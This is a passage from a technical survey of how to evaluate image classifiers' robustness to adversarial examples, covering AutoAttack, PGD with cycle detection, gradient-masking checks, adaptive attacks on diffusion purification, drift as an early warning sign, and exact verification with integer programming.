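None of those attacks scored 100%, because different attacks do best on different images. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced with APGD, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Melamed and colleagues calculated how much computation each attack takes for an image that withstands all four.

| Part | Method | Runs and steps | Passes |
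|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | raises the loss within S | 1 run of 100 | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | seeks the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine classes | 9 runs of 100 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | tries random square-shaped changes, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 | 5,000 |

The total is 9,727 passes, and Square Attack accounts for just over half of it. APGD with Melamed and colleagues' choice of targets needs only 1,900, and in their experiments it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more. Images that fail early need far fewer passes. Scionis and colleagues recorded averages of 192 to 6,691 passes per image for AutoAttack on 13 ℓ∞ test cases.

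The 2020 paper applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. For the exception, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which the model's inventors had obtained using 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack also lowered the accuracy of all nine randomised defences tested, seven of them by more than 10 points.

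These corrections changed how the defences ranked. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for the older model of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the newer defence's accuracy fell to 36.45% and the older one's to 44.04%.

A mixture of attacks is worthwhile because the strongest attack varies from model to model. On one model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, targeted FAB did not lower accuracy, while cross-entropy APGD reduced it to 39.99%, targeted APGD to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44% and the four together to 18.50%. But on most CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack was the weakest of the four by several points. Targeted APGD was the most dependable. It always finished within 12 points of the best single attack, while cross-entropy APGD once fell 89 points behind it.

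Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Because its settings are fixed, the inventor of a defence cannot weaken the attack by choosing poor ones. However, fixed settings also cannot be adjusted to suit an unusual model.

### Stopping when the search goes in circles

A PGD run with a fixed step size often cycles through the same points. This tends to happen on the boundary of the ball, when the gradient points toward a maximum outside it. Projection returns each step to the ball, and the search jumps between two points on either side of the best allowed one. The two-variable example had such cycles, as well as runs that stayed at one corner, which is a cycle of length one.

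Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop a run as soon as it returns to an earlier perturbation. Each step depends only on the current point, so the search would then repeat the same sequence of points. If none of them has produced a wrong label, none will later. This requires a fixed step size, a deterministic model and an attack without momentum.

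Tests on 12 robust models used up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Cycle detection saved up to 96% of the steps and did not change any measured accuracy. It saved about 90% or more on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. It saved less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models because most runs never repeated a point within 1,000 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, it still saved 20% to 60% on several models.

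Stopping early saves steps on the images that PGD fails to break, since the others finish quickly anyway. On every model, half of the images that PGD broke needed no more than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 model, runs on the unbroken images stopped after an average of 35 steps instead of 1,000.

To save memory, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation. Two different perturbations could in principle have the same fingerprint, which would end a run too early, so the guarantee strictly holds only if the program compares the full perturbations.

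Once a run cycles, it has stopped making progress, but another starting point may still succeed. Doldo and colleagues therefore also tried restarting from a new random point after each cycle, with 500 steps in total. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models.

### Plain PGD against APGD

Doldo and colleagues also concluded that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD. They compared the two on seven CIFAR models, using only the cross-entropy loss and up to 500 steps per image. PGD reduced accuracy more than APGD on five of the models. RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for the four CIFAR-100 models among them, at the same budget of 8/255.

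| CIFAR-100 model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 48.41% | 48.19% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing, stronger version | 85.21% | 56.48% | 44.93% | 38.72% |
| Adaptive smoothing, earlier version | 80.18% | 51.01% | 40.22% | 35.15% |
| XCiT-L12 | 70.76% | 38.46% | 38.93% | 35.08% |

AutoAttack's figures are 3.9 to 6.2 points lower than PGD's. On the WideResNet, PGD used 1,000 steps and still missed adversarial examples for at least 552 of the 10,000 test images.

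The AutoAttack column does not show whether PGD or APGD is the better search method. AutoAttack uses a different loss, nine target classes and two further attacks, and it can run almost five times as many passes on an image as 1,000 steps of PGD. Any of these differences could explain the lower figures.

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested one of the seven models, a CIFAR-10 network from 2019, with the same loss, the same ε and five runs of 100 steps. They measured 61.47% accuracy under APGD and 61.86% under PGD with a step of ε/4. Doldo and colleagues got almost the same figure for PGD, 62.02%, but 69.35% for APGD. Even a single run of APGD had reduced accuracy to 61.74% in Croce and Hein's tests. The difference of nearly 8 points therefore probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD, and their other APGD figures may have the same problem.

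The earlier tests, on 43 models, are better evidence, and they favour APGD. But APGD's advantage on ordinary adversarially trained models is often only a few tenths of a point, so PGD with cycle detection remains a sensible first attack. Doldo and colleagues recommend running it first because the slower attacks are then needed only for the images it fails to break. On ImageNet, their PGD results were within 1 point of the leaderboard's figures for all but one model.

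### Sharing queries among minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack uses the same settings for its component attacks on every model and norm. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues instead searched for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They used minimum-norm attacks, which give the whole curve of accuracy against ε in one evaluation.

Their pool held seven attacks. All could aim at chosen target classes, and five could also use random restarts. One was a minimum-norm version of APGD that shrinks its ball after each success and enlarges it after each failure. They ran every attack on 17 training models and then built an ensemble greedily. Starting with no queries, the procedure repeatedly picks the increase in one attack's queries that most improves the average score per added query. If 100 more queries for one attack would add 0.2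 points and 500 more for another would add 0.8, it picks the first, because 0.002 points per query is more than 0.0016.

They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. At 12,000 queries, the shares were as follows.

| Norm | Division of 12,000 queries |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
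| ℓ1 | minimum-norm APGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, minimum-norm APGD 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | minimum-norm APGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

As they run, PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA adjust the balance between causing an error and keeping the perturbation small. FMN changes the radius of its ball, and σ-zero replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the procedure divided APGD's share fairly evenly between the cross-entropy and the DLR loss, which supports using both. Much of the remainder went to restarts. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 queries for their basic run because more queries would rarely have improved the result.

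Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to build them. The table gives the number of defences on which each ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Standard ε only: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

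The clearest gain is under ℓ2. At the standard ε, the largest ensemble reduced accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did on average, and it reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The whole-curve comparison is less exact because AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. This could affect the smallest differences.

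They suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve at 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack on that model could reverse the order. The ensembles contain no gradient-free attack, so they cannot replace Square Attack on a model with misleading gradients.

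### A recommended order of tests

An image that one attack has broken needs no further testing, so cheap attacks should come before expensive ones. For an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, a reasonable order is:

1. Measure clean accuracy and set aside the images that the model already gets wrong.
2. Run PGD on the cross-entropy with a step of ε/4 and cycle detection, stopping at the first wrong label. If hardly any images survive, the model is not robust and the test can end.
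3. Run APGD on the surviving images with a targeted margin or DLR loss. With ten classes, aim at all nine wrong ones. With many more, choose the targets by estimated distance.
4. Run the remaining parts of AutoAttack on the survivors, including Square Attack. For a figure that others can compare with a leaderboard, run the complete standard version on all the images as well.
5. Add a minimum-norm ensemble if the test needs the whole curve or uses an ℓ2 budget, starting with 4,000 queries. This step is also worthwhile for ℓ1, which needs its own projection in the earlier steps.
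6. Write a separate attack for any unusual component in the model. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-100 model that kept 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under APGD with an approximate gradient for the component its designers had added.

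## Detecting a search that has failed

Measured robust accuracy does not show how many adversarial examples the search missed, so the tester needs other evidence that the search worked. A search often misses adversarial examples because of gradient masking, where the examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead the search to them. Gradient masking can be caused by very confident logits or by the curved loss surface of a network after catastrophic overfitting.

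### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from the design of a defence, rather than masking that a network picks up in training. It describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds pixel values causes them, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Numerical errors can also cause shattered gradients.

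Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise each prediction, for example by resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed from one random draw applies only to the model under that draw.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a defence that runs a neural network many times and feeds each output back in. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. Over 100 stages, scaling the gradient by 0.9 at each stage shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

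### Repairing the gradient

To attack a defence that shatters gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner run the real defence on the forward pass but replace the component that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defences clean up an image and return something close to the original. For these, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

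Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss rises by 4 per unit of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5, and the true gradient there is zero, so PGD does not move it. If the attack replaces rounding with the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient is 4. The attack then raises the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises by 0.4.

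A stand-in gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass has to keep the real component. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is the random operation that the defence applies, then

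**∇ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))] ≈ average of ∇L(tⱼ(x)) over k draws**

Averaging the gradient over random draws matters a lot for ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the sign of each gradient entry. If a pixel's gradient entry is normally distributed across draws with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, while the average of 25 draws gives it 84% of the time.

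A change of variables deals with vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose the defence g runs an optimisation loop that moves the input to the nearest "natural" image before passing it to the classifier f. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z. The attacker can then compute the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating through the loop. If the loop moves each input to an image that some generator network can produce, h can be that generator. The search still has to keep h(z) within the allowed distance of the original input x.

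### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these repairs on all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The repaired attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation set specified in each defence's paper.

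| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Repair | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | stand-in | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered, partly random | stand-in and averaging | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | shattered | none needed | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | random | averaging, 10 draws | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | averaging | 0% |
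| PixelDefend | vanishing | stand-in | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | change of variables, then stand-in | 55% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors had to devise an attack for these discrete inputs, and that attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. That version had been trained on only the weak adversarial examples that the inventors' attack produced.

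"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged gradients over those choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though an image counted as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which moves an image towards the nearest one that a generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version shifts them slightly, which made that attack fail. A second attack, which used a stand-in for the defence when computing gradients, succeeded on 45% of images.

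The other two defences were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a cascade variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below its published figure.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of masking. Each compares two attacks, one of which is known in advance to be stronger, so a better result from the weaker attack shows that the search was poor.

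1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local maximum.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Adversarial examples computed on another network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while the white-box attack in the same paper left it at 80%.
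3. **Unlimited perturbations leave some inputs unbroken.** An attacker with no limit can swap the image for one of another class, so success should reach 100%.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.** Random directions are very inefficient in thousands of dimensions. If 100,000 random points in the ball include a success that PGD missed, the gradients are misleading it.
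5. **A larger ε does not help.** Success cannot truly fall as the ball grows, and a much larger ball should give a clearly higher success rate.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several of these checks on CIFAR-10 models. One published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, kept 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the perturbation. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, whereas another published model fell from 59% to 33%. Both results correctly indicated that PGD's search had failed, since AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 39% at 8/255.

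A failed search does not always show every sign. Feature Scatter, another defence in the same comparison, fell to 0% accuracy under unlimited PGD, as it should. But at 8/255 its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack, so a tester who relied only on the unlimited attack would have missed a 28.5-point error in the PGD result.

Gomes adds another check, which looks for a large difference between the results of a one-step attack and a much stronger one. The original list needs this check because of catastrophic overfitting. When a network has collapsed in this way, PGD beats FGSM, as it should, so the network passes the original one-step check even though it clearly masks its gradient at the starting point.

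### A defence that passed all five

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers argued that a defence with none of the five symptoms must be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its inventors had reported none of the five symptoms. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, then attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts.

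| Network | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, PGD | 65.44% | 50.94% |
| Noise on the weights, PGD | 70.26% | 60.60% |
| Noise on the weights, PGD with 25 averaged gradients | 62.70% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to improve robustness by 4.8 points at the smaller budget, but with averaged gradients it reduces robustness by 2.7 points. All five variants of the noise tested on this network showed the same reversal at both budgets.

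The checklist probably missed this because the noise only weakens the search. At 2/255, PGD still did better than FGSM on the noisy network (70.26% against 77.60%), so the attacks kept their expected order even though both were weaker than they should have been. The five signs detect a search that has gone badly wrong, but an error of a few points can be too small to change any of the orderings. This is a serious limitation for research on defences, where a few points often decide which method looks best. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, but say that even this will not catch everything.

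### Designing the attack for the defence

An adaptive evaluation uses an attack designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, even though almost all the papers had included adaptive evaluations.

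Researchers had often tested those defences with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what kind of attack the new one needed. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with simpler attacks, staying as close as they could to plain gradient steps on a suitable loss and adding complications only when that failed.

One of their cases, k-Winners-Take-All, obfuscates gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch different values on. The defence's inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 iterations instead of the original 40. The loss jumped about, and the attack's successes seemed to come by chance. They then plotted the loss near some test images and saw a series of flat steps. The gradient was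 correct on each step but could not be used to predict the loss on the next one.

So the attack estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million perturbed inputs per image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, which means the defence had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training gives on its own.

Better gradients do not help if the attack maximises an unsuitable loss. "The Odds are Odd", another of the thirteen, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and checking whether the logits shift more than usual. It can detect both PGD examples made with the cross-entropy loss, which have abnormally high confidence, and minimum-norm examples, which lie abnormally close to the decision boundary. The paper's own attack averaged gradients over the noise but seldom evaded the detector, because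 it kept the ordinary loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed the attacked image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to 17%. Averaging gradients over the noise as well reduced it to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images.

In a third case, a warning sign correctly indicated a flawed test but suggested the wrong cause. Random perturbations with a few thousand restarts reduced a generative MNIST classifier's accuracy to below 50%, after stronger versions of PGD had failed. The cause was noise in the classifier's scores, although the result looked like masking. The classifier misclassified unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, so enough repetition would produce errors without any perturbation.

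Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They wrote this before language models could write and debug an attack unaided. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this ability by giving language-model agents published image defences to break and scoring how far their attacks succeed on each one. Either way, a human or a program has to study the defence, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do.

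### Purification with diffusion models

Much of the recent work on adaptive attacks concerns diffusion-based purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the incoming image to try to mask the perturbation, cleans the result with the diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. This defence is random, and it is also very deep because one prediction may run the diffusion model dozens of times.

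Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so a long chain of purification steps can fill a graphics processor's memory. Early evaluations therefore approximated the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute it exactly with gradient checkpointing. The program saves only the image after each purification step. On the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time from the saved image, takes that step's derivative and discards the intermediate results. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use on the processor no longer grows with the number of steps.

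The table gives their results for DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Stand-in on the backward pass | 86.08% |
| Approximation used by DiffPure's inventors | 70.64% |
| Exact | 42.75% |

The stand-in method that broke PixelDefend in 2018 does not work here, and a tester who used it as the standard repair would have overstated accuracy by more than 43 percentage points. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a similar failure. An attack that used a separate network as the stand-in left a purification defence with 69% accuracy, higher than its accuracy without any attack. An attack that used full gradients through a weaker, nine-step version of the defence reduced accuracy to 14.1%, but it took two high-end processors two days to process 64 images.

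The exact-gradient result for DiffPure has some independent support. *ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients and measured 45.83%, close to the 45.69% that Du and colleagues obtained when they scored each image with a single random purification.

Du and colleagues found a larger drop for a defence that cleans images with 1,500 steps of an energy-based model, a network that assigns low energy to realistic images. The defence's published accuracy was 54.9%, and the exact attack reduced it to 6.08%. Du and colleagues had to train a smoother version of the model for their attack, so the fair comparison is between the two attacks on that version. Accuracy there is 49.8% under the stand-in attack, almost 44 points higher than under the exact attack.

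Even exact methods can be implemented incorrectly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) checked earlier implementations of checkpointing for purification and found faults in all of them. In one, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others ignored a path by which the original image guides the purification. Each fault weakened the attack and so made the defence look stronger than it was.

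### When the model's answer is random

For a deterministic model, one wrong label proves that an adversarial example exists. A randomized model may label the same input wrongly on one run and correctly on the next, so the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack.

Suppose a perturbed image gets a wrong label in 10% of random purifications. A test that purifies the image once will usually record it as robust. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one success, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the defence takes a majority vote over many purifications, it will label the image correctly.

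Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that single-draw tests understate the danger from repeated submission. Kassis and colleagues agree, and count an image as broken if any of several purifications fails. With corrected gradients, they report robust accuracy below 17.19%. Du and colleagues instead judge the average prediction over 50 purifications, which is one reason their figure for DiffPure is much higher. They also object to stopping an attack at its first wrong label, because a random model may produce that label by chance. When they rescored an earlier attack's final images this way, they measured 61.57% accuracy, compared with 46.88% in the attack's own paper.

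Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things. Counting any failure suits a spam filter that lets a sender try repeatedly. Clean accuracy then has to be counted the same way, because a model that misclassifies a clean image in 5% of draws will do so at least once in ten draws 40% of the time. A paper that compares clean accuracy from one draw with robust accuracy from ten therefore inflates the gap between them.

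Researchers also disagree about whether to average gradients over purifications. Wang and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* that gradients from different purifications can conflict, so that their average helps with none of them, and they attack only the more vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues report that ordinary averaged attacks do better once the gradients are correct, and that the selective method weakens the attack. They had found an error in *DiffHammer*'s gradient code, so its evidence against plain averaging is hard to rely on.

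Kassis and colleagues also built an attack from smooth, low-frequency changes that defeats purification even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduces two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, while its own purifier remains much more robust. The attack limits perceptual distance rather than a norm, so these figures are not comparable with the 8/255 results. *TARO* also tested adversarial examples computed against DiffPure, but this is weak evidence of robustness because Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

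*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a November study of purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, reports more informative checks of its own attack. Continuing the search to 180 steps and adding an APGD run lowered the accuracy of one purifier by 2.5 points and of another by 15, so the shorter attack had not converged on the second. A second check raised the budget to 128/255, enough to turn any altered area plain grey, and accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Guessing, or parts of the page the attacker cannot change, might explain some of that accuracy, but any remainder means the search is still missing perturbations that would succeed. The checks used only 20 and 10 pages, but they give readers some idea of how far to trust the main figures, which few papers do.

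### Drift as an early sign

A search can also fail on a model that wasn't designed to resist it, because the search stops too soon. Huang and colleagues attacked 42 ordinary vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of features for a simple linear classifier, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200 reduced accuracy from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16.

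The 10-step accuracy does not predict which encoders will collapse. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.006 between 10-step accuracy and the later loss, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, −1 means one reverses the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated.

They found a better predictor in data that a short attack already produces. For each correctly classified image, they fix the strongest rival class and record four numbers:

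- M, the margin over that rival on the clean image
- L, the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at x predicts within S
- D₁, the actual drop after one full step in that direction
- D₁₀, the largest drop that 10-step PGD finds, counting the one-step result as a candidate

Drift is the extra drop that the iterative search finds beyond the single step, in units of the predicted drop:

**drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L**

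Consider two images that look the same to an ordinary 10-step test.

| Quantity | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin, M | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Predicted drop, L | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One-step drop, D₁ | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-step drop, D₁₀ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin left, M − D₁₀ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drift | 0 | 0.6 |

Both images are still classified correctly after the attack, with a margin of 0.6. For image A, the linear prediction was exact, and nine more steps did not reduce the margin further. For image B, the single step achieved only 40% of the predicted drop, and the search had to move in a different direction from the original gradient to achieve the rest. More steps may well reduce image B's margin further. A further drop of 0.6 would bring it to zero, which corresponds to a total drift of 0.9.

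Real images behave in much the same way. On one encoder, Huang and colleagues compared images whose 10-step results were similar. Of the images with an accurate one-step prediction and little drift, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those where a large one-step shortfall and a large drift cancelled out. On five encoders, a 500-step attack broke 27.9% of the images with this cancellation that had survived 200 steps, but none of the 478 survivors that had neither shortfall nor drift.

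Across all 42 encoders, the rank correlation between median drift at 10 steps and the later loss was +0.811. The 95% interval, which allows for similarity between encoders from the same family, runs from +0.42 to +0.95, so the correlation is clearly positive but its strength is uncertain. The relationship also held for 11 further encoders (+0.882) and under an ℓ∞ budget (+0.819).

Drift can help a tester decide which encoders to run the 200-step attack on. Seventeen of the encoders lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. A tester with enough computing time to attack only 11 encoders for 200 steps would find 11 of the 17 by choosing those with the highest drift, and 5 by choosing those with the highest 10-step survival. Choosing at random would find 4 or 5.

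Low drift does not guarantee robustness. If masking makes both the single step and the iterative search fail, D₁ and D₁₀ are both small, and so is their difference. The evidence on defended models is also limited. Huang and colleagues compared only four adversarially robust encoders with ordinary counterparts, and none of the robust encoders lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. Their margins were so large relative to the budget of 0.25 that the longer attack had little chance of breaking them, so the study does not show how well drift works at the larger budgets normally used to test such models.

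## Bounding the error with exact and certified methods

When every attack fails on an image, the tester can use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the image has no adversarial example in S. The share of test images for which the verifier succeeds is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Combining attacks with proofs

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack. Attacks cause errors on 350 of the 900, and a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation causes an error on 480 of the others.

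| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 100 |
| Broken by an attack | 350 |
| Proved safe | 480 |
| Undecided | 70 |

Worst-case accuracy on this test set is at least 48%, because 480 images are certainly safe, and at most 55%, because 450 certainly fail. Each of the 70 undecided images either has an adversarial example that the attacks missed or is safe but too hard for the verifier. If a stronger attack breaks 20 of them and a longer verifier run proves 30 safe, the range narrows to between 51% and 53%. The range doesn't include sampling error. With 1,000 images, an estimate of worst-case accuracy on new images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, even if no image is left undecided.

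An attack within a perturbation set S cannot succeed on an image that has been proved safe for S. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack, and notes that certified accuracy can never be higher. If it is, the attack or the certifier has a bug, or they used different perturbation sets.

### Why the exact maximum is hard to find

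Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would reduce to a linear function of the image, and a linear programme could find its lowest margin. But ReLUs switch on and off as the image changes. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to 2²⁰ on-off patterns, about a million, and one with 300 has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many patterns never occur within S, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

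Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given box makes a ReLU network's outputs meet a given linear condition. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cite this result in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), along with a later proof for even simpler networks.

The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula, such as "A or not B or C", holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

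**ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)**

is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up such expressions for all the clauses returns zero exactly when the whole formula holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 must not count as solutions, so the network also computes ReLU(A) − 2 × ReLU(A − ½) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether some input in the box makes both sums zero would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

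Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can check every ReLU network in polynomial time. A particular trained network may still be easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 networks encoding 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables within the time limit. Attacks can also still succeed, and a successful δ is a short proof that an image is unsafe. No known kind of proof stays short for every safe image.

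### Exact answers from integer programming

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer programme, which standard software can solve exactly. A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. The ℓ∞ ball, the limits on pixel values and the network's linear layers already have the required form, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated.

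Let s be the input of a ReLU and r its output, and suppose that s is known to lie between l and h. If h is zero or less, r is always 0. If l is zero or more, r always equals s. Such a ReLU is stable and needs no extra variable. If l is negative and h is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the programme describes it with a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

**r ≥ 0,  r ≥ s,  r ≤ h × b,  r ≤ s − l × (1 − b)**

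When b is 1, the last condition becomes r ≤ s, so r must equal s. When b is 0, the third condition becomes r ≤ 0, so r must be 0. The solver then looks for an allowed image and a 0-or-1 value for each b that give some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. Such an image is an adversarial example, and if the solver shows that none exists, the original image is safe from every allowed perturbation.

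The time needed to check an image depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total, so tight limits l and h save a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits for every ReLU, then run slower linear programmes only for those still unstable. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 were unstable for images within 0.1 of the original, and checking an image took 3.5 seconds. When they computed the limits over all valid images instead of only those within 0.1, the time rose to 58 seconds.

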